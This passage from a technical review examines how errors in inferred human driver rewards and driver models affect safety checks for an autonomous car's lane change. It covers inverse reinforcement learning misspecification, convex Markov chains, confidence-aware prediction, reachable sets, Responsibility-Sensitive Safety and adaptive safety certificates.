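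Differences between drivers can cause errors just as large. If half of all drivers have a weight of −1 on closeness and the other half have −3, any single fitted value is wrong by at least 1 for at least one group. Recent work therefore fits several rewards. *HAD-Gen* (2025) sorts vehicles into clusters by driving style and infers a separate reward function for each cluster. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also learns separate weights for each group of drivers, but assumes that all groups obey the same constraints, such as speed limits and lane boundaries. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a pattern common to all drivers with weights for a particular driving culture.

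Grouping drivers leaves less data for each fit. With five equal groups, the chance error in each group's weights is about 2.2 times as large as in a pooled fit. The white car also has to identify the orange driver's group, perhaps from only a few seconds of her driving.

### Drivers who choose differently from the model

The noisily rational model assumes that a driver considers the whole horizon, knows all her options and deviates from the best one only at random. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people who break such assumptions in known ways, so that the inferred rewards can be compared with the true ones.

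In their driving test, a simulated driver merges into a lane with two slower cars. The researchers varied how many steps ahead she planned and gave the inference method the correct number. The table shows their results, and its last column is calculated for weights of length 1 and feature vectors of length at most 5.

| Steps planned | Information gained about her speed weight | Cosine similarity to true weights | Normalised return | Guaranteed δ |
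|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 | 5.7 |

There were four possible speed weights, so a recording could reveal at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information about a driver's weight. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her speed weight was, so her driving revealed almost nothing about it. When drivers planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. Short-sighted driving therefore revealed more about the speed weight, provided the model accounted for the driver's short planning horizon.

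At seven steps, the recovered weights pointed about 70 degrees away from the true ones, even though the search started at the true weights. The trajectory that maximised the recovered reward still earned 86 per cent of the best possible return, on a scale where driving straight on at constant speed earns zero, so badly wrong weights can produce fairly good driving. But even a cosine similarity of 0.999 guarantees only a δ of about 0.22, which is twice the lane change's threshold.

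Chan and colleagues inferred rewards much less accurately when they treated biased people as noisily rational. In small random decision problems, this could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. The wrong model also seriously harmed inference in the car environment. In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. Treating her as noisily rational leads to the inference that she values the small reward highly. But assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was in many cases still much better than assuming noisy rationality.

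A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose drivers prefer braking to holding their speed by 2 units of reward, so they brake in 88 per cent of merges when they can. But in a third of the recorded merges, a lorry is too close behind for the driver to brake. The recordings therefore show braking in 59 per cent of merges, and a model fitted on the assumption that braking was always possible gives a preference of only 0.35 units. The white car still predicts that the orange driver will brake, even when there is a lorry behind her.

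*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) tested mistakes about which options a person had, using grid worlds with 24 simulated cases of each kind of mistake. It measured regret, the reward lost compared with inference from the correct set of options. The median was zero for every kind, but one kind had a mean of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In that kind, the model included the best option, which the person did not have, and left out some options that she did have. Her choice could then be the worst option in the model, which led the model to infer the opposite of her preferences. For the other kinds, regret was never above 1.7 where the study gives a maximum.

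Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the harmful combination less likely. They also prove that expected regret is zero if a person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. Neither condition holds for the lorry, because it changes what the driver does and always removes an option.

Sometimes a driver has an option but doesn't know that she needs it. If the orange car's driver has not noticed the white car, she will hold her speed even if R_H describes her preferences exactly. The error bound covers her behavior only if it exceeds half the learned reward she appears to lose by holding her speed.

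In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver that attends to only part of the scene and tends to ignore ice. They applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to 100 of the driver's trajectories, with the true penalties for hitting cones and cars supplied and a reward for driving on ice added to the model. No such reward reproduced the driver's behaviour. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, whereas a driver simulated with the fitted reward mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

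The researchers then estimated drivers' attention habits directly, in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The dataset supplied the movements of the surrounding vehicles, but the 215 drivers were simulated. The method needed at least 80 trajectories per driver, about 12 minutes of driving, and assumed the reward was already known. In a simpler grid test, it recovered a habit of ignoring cones more accurately than one of ignoring parked cars, although the penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone.

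Learning both the reward and how the driver chooses would avoid that assumption. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recounts that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that inferring both is generally impossible, so engineers have to assume one or bring in other data.

### When a small behavioural error becomes a large reward error

Every model of how drivers choose is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure behavioural error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of a person's actions and their probability under the model.

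The discouraging result applies whenever actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are. For any set of recordings, one can construct a driver who behaves as the model predicts, except that if she has a particular set of weights, she is far more likely than predicted to choose actions within a tiny interval around each recorded one. Narrower intervals contain less of the total probability, so the divergence can be made arbitrarily small. In an example by Hong and colleagues, the relative probability inside the interval is a billion times too high, but an interval 10⁻¹² wide still contains less than a thousandth of the total.

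The recorded actions are now the most probable ones for a driver with a particular set of weights, which can be anywhere in the permitted range. Fitting the original model to these actions gives different weights. According to the theorem, the squared error in the weights is more than half the largest squared distance between any two permitted sets of weights. But if the fitted weights lie in the middle of the range, the construction can produce a squared error of at most a quarter of that largest squared distance.

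This driver, like the one in the proof of the 2019 theorem, has implausibly precise preferences. She rarely chooses exactly the recorded acceleration, but she favours it far more than one slightly above or below it. Hong and colleagues consider such a driver unlikely in practice.

Their encouraging result requires "strong log-concavity", which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the weights, curves downward at a rate of at least c. Then

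expected squared weight error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the driver gets into. With unlimited recordings, the fit chooses the weights with the smallest divergence from the driver's actual behaviour. If the true weights have divergence K, the fitted weights have a divergence between 0 and K, so the divergence rises by at most K from the fitted weights to the true ones. If the two are a distance e apart, the curvature makes that rise at least ½ce². So ½ce² is at most K, and e is at most √(2K/c). This argument needs the curvature only in the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also require it of the real person.

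For a noisily rational driver with linear features, c is the smallest variance of any unit-length combination of the features. If distance from the lane's center and distance from the road's edge nearly always change together, c is close to zero and the bound is useless. The assumption can also fail in other ways, as in Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best choice when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

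The bound is linear in the squared error, so the weight error shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. If c is 1, a root-mean-square weight error of 0.005 requires an average divergence of 0.0000125. For a driver who brakes half the time, the model would have to predict how often the driver brakes to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Experiments with one unknown number

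Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward, using three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth 3. The inference method chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about the future. As their behaviour diverged from the model, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally.

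The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The simulated pilots misjudged their thrust or had not finished learning the game. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates between 0 and 1. The researchers repeated each fit on ten samples of 10,000 observations.

Ten people played a version with simpler controls to provide the human data. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then blended it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot to form the assumed model. The error in the pad's position shrank as the blend got closer to the imitation, and no small change in the model caused a sudden large error.

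These experiments make a sudden failure look less likely, but each had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew its true value. The driver reward has five weights, and nobody knows their true values. The theory also guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. If a person on one of the grids uses a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.98, the formula for this bias shows only that the divergence is at most 500. The squared error in the goal's value can't exceed 4 anyway, so the resulting bound on it is informative only if c is above 250.

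### Why Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. They disagree with Hong and colleagues partly because the two groups measure distance differently. Suppose one noisily rational driver prefers braking to holding her speed by 0.001, and another prefers holding her speed by 0.001. The first brakes 50.025 per cent of the time and the second 49.975 per cent, so a tiny mistake in the model of how people choose is enough to make one look like the other. Hong and colleagues compare weights without rescaling them, so they would count the resulting error in the reward as tiny. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which first scales both rewards to the same length. The distance between these two drivers' rewards is then 1, the maximum.

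Like the measure that Hong and colleagues use, the error bound δ doesn't rescale rewards, so it is closer to that measure than to the STARC distance. But if holding speed ends in a collision, the flip threshold here is only 0.0005, and the reversal that the STARC distance detects changes the verdict.

The papers also differ in which rewards they allow. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.99, meaning that she multiplies future reward by 0.99 per step. As explained earlier, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to her reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves her behaviour unchanged over a long future, so recordings cannot reveal it. If the model uses 0.98 instead, the addition leaves an extra 0.01Φ(s′) at each step. With Φ at 5,000, that is 50 units per step, enough to outweigh her other preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can therefore put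 the learned reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, an angle of about 60 degrees. They prove the same for errors about how the driver believes the world responds to her actions. A year earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar behaviour.

Hong and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that the recordings single out one true set of weights. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false for most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the permitted rewards might remove some of their own negative results, as long as the true reward is still permitted. The white car's formula restricts rewards to five features with bounded weights. This excludes an arbitrary Φ of 5,000, but it also leaves out the sleeping child. An engineer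 who relies on the restriction has to assume that no important feature is missing.

Some errors in the model of choice do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that the noisily rational model tolerates any error in the consistency parameter β, because such an error only rescales the reward, though rescaling can make δ very large. It also shows that the model correctly identifies the best actions for anyone who takes them most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. Models that assume perfect choices tolerate no error. These results require unlimited data, a finite number of states and actions, and a reward formula flexible enough to fit the observed behaviour. Even then, identifying the best action does not give the reward gap between it and the best colliding response, and the flip threshold depends on that gap.

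### From an average error to the worst trajectory

The bound from Hong and colleagues limits the squared weight error averaged over possible sets of recordings, so it does not directly limit δ for the one set an engineer has. Suppose 99 sets in 100 give exactly the right weights, and the last gives an error of 0.05. The root-mean-square error is then 0.005, which seems to meet the requirement for the intersection. But if the engineer has the last set, δ could be as high as 0.25, ten times the threshold. If she knows only the mean square, then to be 99 per cent sure that her weight error is below 0.005 she would need to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.0005, which requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

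The behavioural error is also an average over the situations drivers normally encounter. Suppose one recorded scene in 1,000 is a tight merge where the model predicts that the driver will brake 99 per cent of the time, but she brakes half the time. If the model is perfect in every other scene, the average divergence is 0.0016. A model that is wrong by about three percentage points in every scene has the same average divergence.

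## Safety checks that allow for a wrong driver model

When engineers cannot bring the error in R_H below the flip threshold, they can change the check so that its verdict depends less on the model being right. They can give each of the driver's possible moves a range of probabilities, widen the predictions whenever she does something unexpected, or ignore her preferences and consider only what her car could physically do. Each of these methods makes the white car more cautious, and with enough caution it would never change lanes in traffic.

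### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A Markov chain describes a driver as moving between a few states, such as "in the right lane" and "off the road", with a fixed probability for each move. Engineers estimate these probabilities from recordings, so all of them are slightly wrong. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) allows for this with a convex Markov chain, which gives each state a set of possible lists of probabilities for the moves from that state, instead of a single list. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two lists in the set is also in it. The check uses the worst list in each state's set to find the highest risk that the data allow.

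The study models a driver whose own car may leave the road, not a second car that reacts to hers. Several people drove four courses in a simulator while a Kinect camera recorded their posture and a phone app prompted them to take calls or send texts. The researchers grouped the recordings into 150 clusters by road situation and posture, and used the steering in each cluster to predict the car's path over the next 1.2 seconds. They estimated the probability p₀ of leaving the road as the share of a cluster's trajectories that ended off it.

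The simpler of the study's two kinds of set puts an interval around each estimate:

CL × p₀ ≤ p ≤ (2 − CL) × p₀

CL is a "confidence level" between 0 and 1. The likelihood set instead contains every list of probabilities f that explains the recordings nearly as well as the estimates do:

(the sum of h · ln f over all next states) ≥ a cut-off

Here h is how often each move occurred, and the cut-off depends on CL.

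The name "confidence level" (CL) is misleading because a higher CL shrinks both sets, whereas in ordinary statistics a higher confidence level gives a larger region. At a CL of 1, only the estimate remains. For the likelihood set, the study's 95 per cent corresponds to an ordinary 5 per cent region. If five of 100 recorded trajectories leave the road, the likelihood set at a CL of 0.95 allows a risk of up to 6.4 per cent, whereas an ordinary 95 per cent region calculated in the same way allows up to 13.5 per cent.

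The interval allows only 5.25 per cent at the same confidence level, however few trajectories were recorded. If no recorded trajectory left the road, the interval contains only zero, and the check treats leaving the road as impossible. The likelihood set would still allow a risk of about 0.2 per cent. For common moves, the interval is wider than the likelihood set. Around an estimate of 80 per cent, the interval runs from 76 to 84 per cent and the likelihood set from about 78 to 82. More data would shrink only the likelihood set.

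The researchers applied both sets, at a confidence level of 0.95, to a road with two bends. A model with single probabilities gave a much lower risk of leaving the road than either set did. Sadigh and colleagues consider that model potentially too optimistic and the interval model possibly overcautious, and they prefer the likelihood set as a compromise. Distracted drivers had a higher risk than attentive ones, though the difference varied from person to person. An obstacle before the first bend raised the risk for all three drivers whose results the study shows. The study compares the models only with one another, not with how often people left the road in further drives, so it doesn't establish which model was most accurate.

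A small widening can reverse a verdict. Suppose the orange driver has a 5 per cent risk of a collision at each of three steps, and the specification allows a total of 15 per cent. (Both figures are far too high for a real road.) With single probabilities, the total is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, and the plan passes. With intervals at a CL of 0.9, the risk per step can be as high as 5.5 per cent, which makes the total 15.6 per cent, and the plan fails. The verdict changes at a CL of about 0.945, so the plan would just pass at the study's setting of 0.95.

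A bound on the reward error also gives a range of probabilities. Suppose the orange driver is noisily rational, so that higher-reward responses are exponentially more likely, and her true reward is within δ of the learned one. The error that most favours a collision adds δ to the reward of every colliding response and subtracts δ from that of every other, which multiplies the odds of a collision by exp(2δ). If each of the three steps is a separate choice with an error of this size, the total probability of a collision passes 15 per cent once δ exceeds about 0.028. At a δ of 0.11, the threshold in the simulated lane change, it is about 17 per cent.

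An error of 0.11 raises the total risk by only three percentage points if the driver is noisily rational, but a smaller error can replace a safe response with a certain collision if she always takes her best option. Modeling the driver as noisily rational avoids that jump, but it can't support a claim that the cars will never collide, because such a driver has some chance of choosing any response.

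The 2014 model also assumes that a driver stays attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre. It doesn't represent a driver who looks down at her phone halfway through a bend, and wider ranges around the probabilities for attentive driving may not account for this change. Sadigh and colleagues leave changes in attention during a manoeuvre to future work.

### Trusting the model less after a surprise

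A fixed range has to be wide enough for the least predictable driver, even when the person in the orange car is doing what the model predicts. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the width during the encounter. It uses the number β from the noisily rational model to measure how far to trust that model, although β normally describes how consistently a person chooses high-reward options. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after each action it observes. Expected actions make high values more probable, while surprising actions shift probability to low values, which spread the prediction over more of the person's options.

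Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 higher for braking than for holding speed, and the white car's model allows only two values of β, 10 and 0.1. At 10 the orange driver brakes 99 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 she brakes 51 per cent of the time. The white car initially assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the higher value, so it predicts a 95 per cent chance of braking. If she then holds her speed once, the probability of the higher value drops to 11 per cent, and the predicted chance of braking at the next step drops to 57 per cent. The probability of the higher value recovers more slowly than it falls, since one observation of braking raises it from 50 per cent to only 66 per cent.

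Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then simulated a quadcopter flying among them. They compared a version with adjustable trust to two versions with fixed values of β, one high (10) and one low (0.05). When people walked straight to a goal the quadcopter knew about, all three performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from its model, the adjustable version generally kept farther away from them than either fixed version and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the adjustable version was several seconds faster.

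In these tests, adjusting trust did not reduce speed. But the tests used recorded walkers, who could not react to the quadcopter. The method also assumes that people don't react, whereas the white car's plan depends on the orange driver reacting.

The method's collision estimate is also too low, because it takes the highest collision probability at any one moment as the probability for the whole path. For the three steps at 5 per cent, the estimate would be 5 per cent, but the total is 14.3 per cent if the steps are independent. The true probability is usually between the two, because a person who is well clear of the robot at one moment is probably still clear of it at the next. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate tends to be too low and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

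Adjusting β may not help if the person wants something that the model leaves out. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues describe a robot that expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. Under the model, each step straight ahead is moderately likely, but a long series of them is very unlikely. If each step had a probability of 20 per cent, the probability of five in a row would be only 0.03 per cent. In simulation, a robot that relied on the full probability calculation collided with her.

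The alternative method uses the probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, based on a cut-off. It then predicts every position a person could reach through likely actions, without multiplying their probabilities. If the probability of each of her actions is above the cut-off under the robot's current beliefs, the prediction contains her position. If the cut-off is too high, the prediction can leave out places she will go. The robot avoided the person in simulation, and a small wheeled robot avoided a real person.

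Bansal and colleagues also calculate how long a robot takes to regain confidence in its model. In their example, the robot starts by assigning a 90 per cent probability to a walker wandering at random, although she is walking roughly straight ahead. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90 per cent probability to her walking straight, depending on how informative her steps are. A white car that learned at a similar speed might miss the gap before it regained confidence in its model.

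### A cut-off is an error bound

Discarding improbable trajectories is equivalent to choosing an error bound. Suppose a check keeps every response u whose probability density is at least a fraction c of the highest density. If M is the learned reward of the driver's best response, the condition is

exp(β · R_H(u)) ≥ c · exp(β · M)

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

R_H(u) ≥ M − ln(1/c)/β

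This is the near-optimal set, which contains the responses within 2δ of the best one, with

2δ = ln(1/c)/β

Halving the trust β therefore doubles the error bound δ. The table shows δ for several cut-offs. Its last column gives the share of the model's predicted responses that each cut-off discards, for a driver who chooses ten control values and a reward that falls quadratically away from its peak. That share does not depend on β.

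| Cut-off c | δ at β = 10 | δ at β = 1 | δ at β = 0.1 | Predicted responses discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the peak | 0.011 | 0.11 | 1.1 | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 23 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.46 | 4.6 | 46 | 5% |

A cut-off at 1 per cent of the peak discards half of the model's predicted driver responses, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Keeping 95 per cent of them requires a cut-off of about 0.01 per cent. With that cut-off, δ falls below the lane change's threshold of 0.11 only if β exceeds 42, assuming that the threshold uses the same reward scale. Few drivers are likely to be predictable enough to have a β that high.

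Lowering β widens the set of responses around the one with the highest learned reward. If the orange driver's favourite response has a low learned reward, the set includes it only after including every response that scores higher. Lowering β has the same effect whether she is careless or has preferences that differ from the learned ones, but a better reward function would help only in the second case.

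Another weakness is that trust falls only after the driver has done something unexpected. If she drives normally until the white car starts to merge, and then refuses to brake, the white car enters the merge with a high β based on how she drove on an empty stretch of road.

### Everything the other car could do

Reachable sets avoid this problem because they don't use preferences. Suppose the white car has just pulled in ahead of the orange car at the same speed. If the orange car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², then after two seconds it can be anywhere from 16 metres behind to 6 metres ahead of where it would be at a constant speed. These positions form its forward reachable set. A white car that keeps a constant speed needs a gap of more than 6 metres to be sure of staying clear for those two seconds.

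That requirement doesn't account for the white car's response. If the white car can accelerate away at 2 m/s², the orange car gains at most 2 metres on it in two seconds. The backward reachable tube accounts for this response. It contains every situation from which the human driver could force a collision within the time considered, whatever the white car did. In this example, the tube includes gaps of up to 2 metres.

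As long as the white car stays outside the tube and takes evasive action when it reaches the edge, no error in R_H can reverse the verdict. The check covers every action the orange driver can take within the assumed limits, even if she wants a crash. But the verdict depends on those limits. If her car can accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of 3, the white car needs a gap of 4 metres instead of 2. Engineers can measure how fast cars accelerate, though, and can see directly how an error in the limit affects the gap.

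Such a tube is hard to compute exactly when the cars have many variables, and a tube learned from data has its own errors. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, discussed earlier, addresses those errors.

Merging becomes difficult when a car guards against every action another driver could physically take. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) simulates a car joining a roundabout while another driver makes room for it. When the car guards against all of that driver's physically possible actions, it takes unnecessary evasive action and then abandons the merge.

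The solution combines the tube with adjustable trust. The car estimates β and whether the other driver is leading (expecting the car to adapt to her) or following (adapting to the car). It discards improbable trajectories and uses the strongest acceleration, braking and steering in the rest as the limits for a smaller tube. If the driver behaves unexpectedly, β falls, the limits widen and the tube grows back towards its full size. A planner controls the car until it reaches the edge of the tube, where a safety controller takes over.

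Tian and colleagues tested this in simulation with rational drivers who follow the model, noisy drivers who follow it imperfectly, and distracted drivers who ignore the other car and keep their controls constant. The table shows how often the safety controller took over, averaged over 20 encounters with each kind of driver.

| Scene | Driver | Override rate, full tube | Override rate, adjustable tube |
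|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Rational | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway lane change | Rational | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway lane change | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway lane change | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who roughly followed the model, the adjustable tube removed well over half of the interventions. With distracted drivers it was almost as cautious as the full tube. Neither version had a collision, but 20 encounters without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent.

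Two further tests each removed one part of the method. When the car kept its trust in the model fixed, it collided with distracted drivers in 25 per cent of the roundabout encounters. When it adjusted its trust but used a model in which drivers ignore other cars, it had no collisions with rational drivers. However, its override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube, because the model fit cooperative driving so badly that the car almost never trusted it.

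The method discards any trajectory with a probability below 0.001, a cut-off that may be too high when there are many samples. If β is so low that all trajectories are equally likely, each of 500 sampled trajectories has a probability of 0.002, and the method keeps them all. With 2,000 samples, each would have a probability of 0.0005, and the method would discard them all just when the car should be most cautious. A cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely trajectory would not depend on the number of samples.

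Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers. The adjustable tube classified fewer of them as unsafe than the full tube did, but people still regularly drove into situations it would have forbidden. Even a tube calculated with hindsight, from the strongest controls the other driver later used, was more cautious than real drivers. People accept positions in which the other driver could cause a crash, presumably because they don't expect her to. Replaying recordings can show that a check is stricter than human driving, but not how many collisions it would prevent, because the recorded cars can't respond to it.

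### Assuming that other drivers behave reasonably

Physical limits alone also allow for a driver who sees the white car brake and does nothing. If the white car stops, she will hit it however large the gap is. A usable rule therefore has to assume that she will eventually brake, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes assumptions of this kind. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed RSS as a standard that every self-driving car would have to meet. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes it as a set of mathematical rules with a theorem that a car following them avoids collisions if the assumptions behind them hold.

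Stopping distances are enough to show how such a rule works. Suppose the white car has merged ahead of the orange car and both are travelling at speed v. The white car might brake as hard as B. The rule assumes that the orange driver reacts within a time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b, where b is no greater than B. She can stop without hitting the white car if the gap is larger than

vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

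At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a b of 4 m/s² and a B of 8 m/s², the gap has to exceed about 64 metres. Her preferences don't appear in the formula, so no error in R_H can affect the result. The result is sensitive to the assumed reaction time, though, because each extra half second adds 12.5 metres to the required gap. A 70-metre gap passes if she reacts within about 1.24 seconds and fails if she takes longer, so 1.24 seconds serves as a flip threshold for her reaction time.

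The rule would also rarely let the white car merge, because it requires 64 metres behind the car, and drivers who keep the commonly taught two-second distance leave only 50 metres at this speed. Engineers could shorten the required gap to 38 metres by assuming that she brakes harder, with a b of 6 m/s², but the verdict would then no longer cover a driver who brakes more gently.

Computer-checked proofs support some of these rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that cars following RSS do not collide longitudinally (along the road). This result carries over to program code generated from the verified model. The proof does not cover sideways movement, which a lane change also involves.

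*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that there would be no accidents if all cars in traffic followed the RSS rules. But the orange driver might not follow them, for example because she is looking at her phone. If she hits the white car from behind, the white car may still have complied with every rule. RSS can therefore support the verdict that the white car behaved acceptably, but it can guarantee the stronger specification that the two cars never collide only if she follows the rules too.

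In April 2022, IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving published IEEE 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions that safety models have to make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea by asking whether a car should expect others to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or to do only what experience suggests is foreseeable.

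Engineers still have to choose values for the listed assumptions. A companion document, IEEE (2024), recommends ways to find suitable values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario develops and validate them by analysing the safety model's output. An amendment to the original standard followed in 2025. These documents make the choice of limits easier to inspect and criticise. But the limits still come from observations of how people drive, and a driver who exceeds them can cause a collision that the check did not cover.

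### The smallest change that causes a failure

Engineers who are unsure of the limits they have assumed can try to work out how far those limits would have to move before the car fails. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of changes to a system under which it still meets its specification on every possible trajectory. Computing this set is intractable for the systems they study, so they search for the smallest change that causes a failure.

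The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a change, such as a lead car that brakes harder than expected. The lower layer then runs simulations under that change and looks for a trajectory that breaks the specification. The results of these simulations guide the next proposal towards smaller changes that still cause a failure. Each run is limited to 100 proposals with 100 simulations each.

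Zhang and colleagues tried this on six simulated systems, including an adaptive cruise control that has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. For the cruise control, they varied the mass of the controlled car and the lead car's lowest and highest acceleration. The smallest change that led to a failure measured 0.110 on a scale that combines all these parameters. A second version of the search also compared each worst trajectory with the worst one under normal conditions, to help choose which direction to try. It found 110 failures instead of 43, but the smallest change that led to one was larger, at 0.138.

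As in the 2019 study, such a figure is only an upper limit on the true threshold. The second version alone would have suggested that the cruise control tolerated changes of up to 0.138. The combined scale also makes the figure hard to interpret, since 0.110 could mean a slightly heavier car, a slightly more abrupt lead driver or a bit of both.

Unlike the 2019 study, this kind of search lets the controller respond to the other car throughout each simulation. Engineers could use the same two layers for the lane change by having the upper layer vary the five weights in the simulated driver's reward. The search would then return the smallest weight error it found that causes a collision even when the controller replans.

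### Certificates that change with the evidence

Some newer methods update the safety condition itself while the car is driving. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that has to stay in its lane without knowing how slippery the road is. The car keeps a probability distribution for the friction and updates it with each measurement. It uses this distribution to calculate Ψ, the probability of staying within the permitted distance of the lane's centre over a long horizon.

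At each step, the car may choose only controls that keep the expected value of Ψ high enough. In the simplest version, with time counted in steps, the condition is

expected next Ψ ≥ Ψ − a · (Ψ − target)

where a is between 0 and 1. If the target is 0.90, Ψ is 0.96 and a is 0.5, the next value has to be at least 0.93 on average. The margin above the target therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − a of its size at each step, on average, and never becomes negative. A car that starts above the target has an expected safety probability above it at every later time.

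In 30 simulations on icy roads, the method stayed above the target of 0.90 even when the car planned only ten steps ahead. Two other controllers were reliable only when they planned farther ahead. In tests across a wider range of road conditions, the method was safer than both at a similar average speed.

The car also recovered from a wrong starting assumption. In one set of tests, users said that an icy road was dry, and a language model made an initial estimate of the friction from their instructions. These estimates averaged between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the language model, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimates down to about 0.35, and the car stayed within its safety limits in 94 to 100 per cent of runs.

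The guarantee is about an average, so an expected safety probability of 0.90 could mean that nine drives in ten are perfectly safe and the tenth is certain to fail. It also relies on the car's current beliefs. Measurements can correct a wrong belief about friction, because the car gets a new reading at every step while the road stays the same. But the orange driver may give the white car only a few seconds of evidence, most of it from before the merge, and she can change her mind. Wang and colleagues leave situations with several agents to future work.

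## Evidence from current simulators and from the road

The collisions that Sadigh and colleagues found came from one planner, one driver model and two scenes. Developers now test planners in thousands of recorded scenes, and several recent studies have run the same planners among different simulated drivers. Changing the drivers changed the results, and sometimes reversed which of two planners looked better. Only one of these studies varied the drivers' preferences, and none searched for the smallest change that causes a collision.

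### Three kinds of simulated traffic

In a closed-loop test, the planner controls one simulated car, and its mistakes affect what happens next. Something else controls the other cars. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines the collision rate as the share of simulated runs that contain a collision. A fault in either the planner or the simulated traffic can cause a collision, so the rate depends on both.

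The simplest simulated traffic replays a recording of real traffic. If the driver of the orange car held her speed in the recording, the replayed car also holds its speed when the white car merges, and runs into it. Such a collision is weak evidence of how a real driver would have reacted.

nuPlan, the benchmark built from real driving logs, also offers rule-based traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

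acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)ᵏ − (s\*/s)²]

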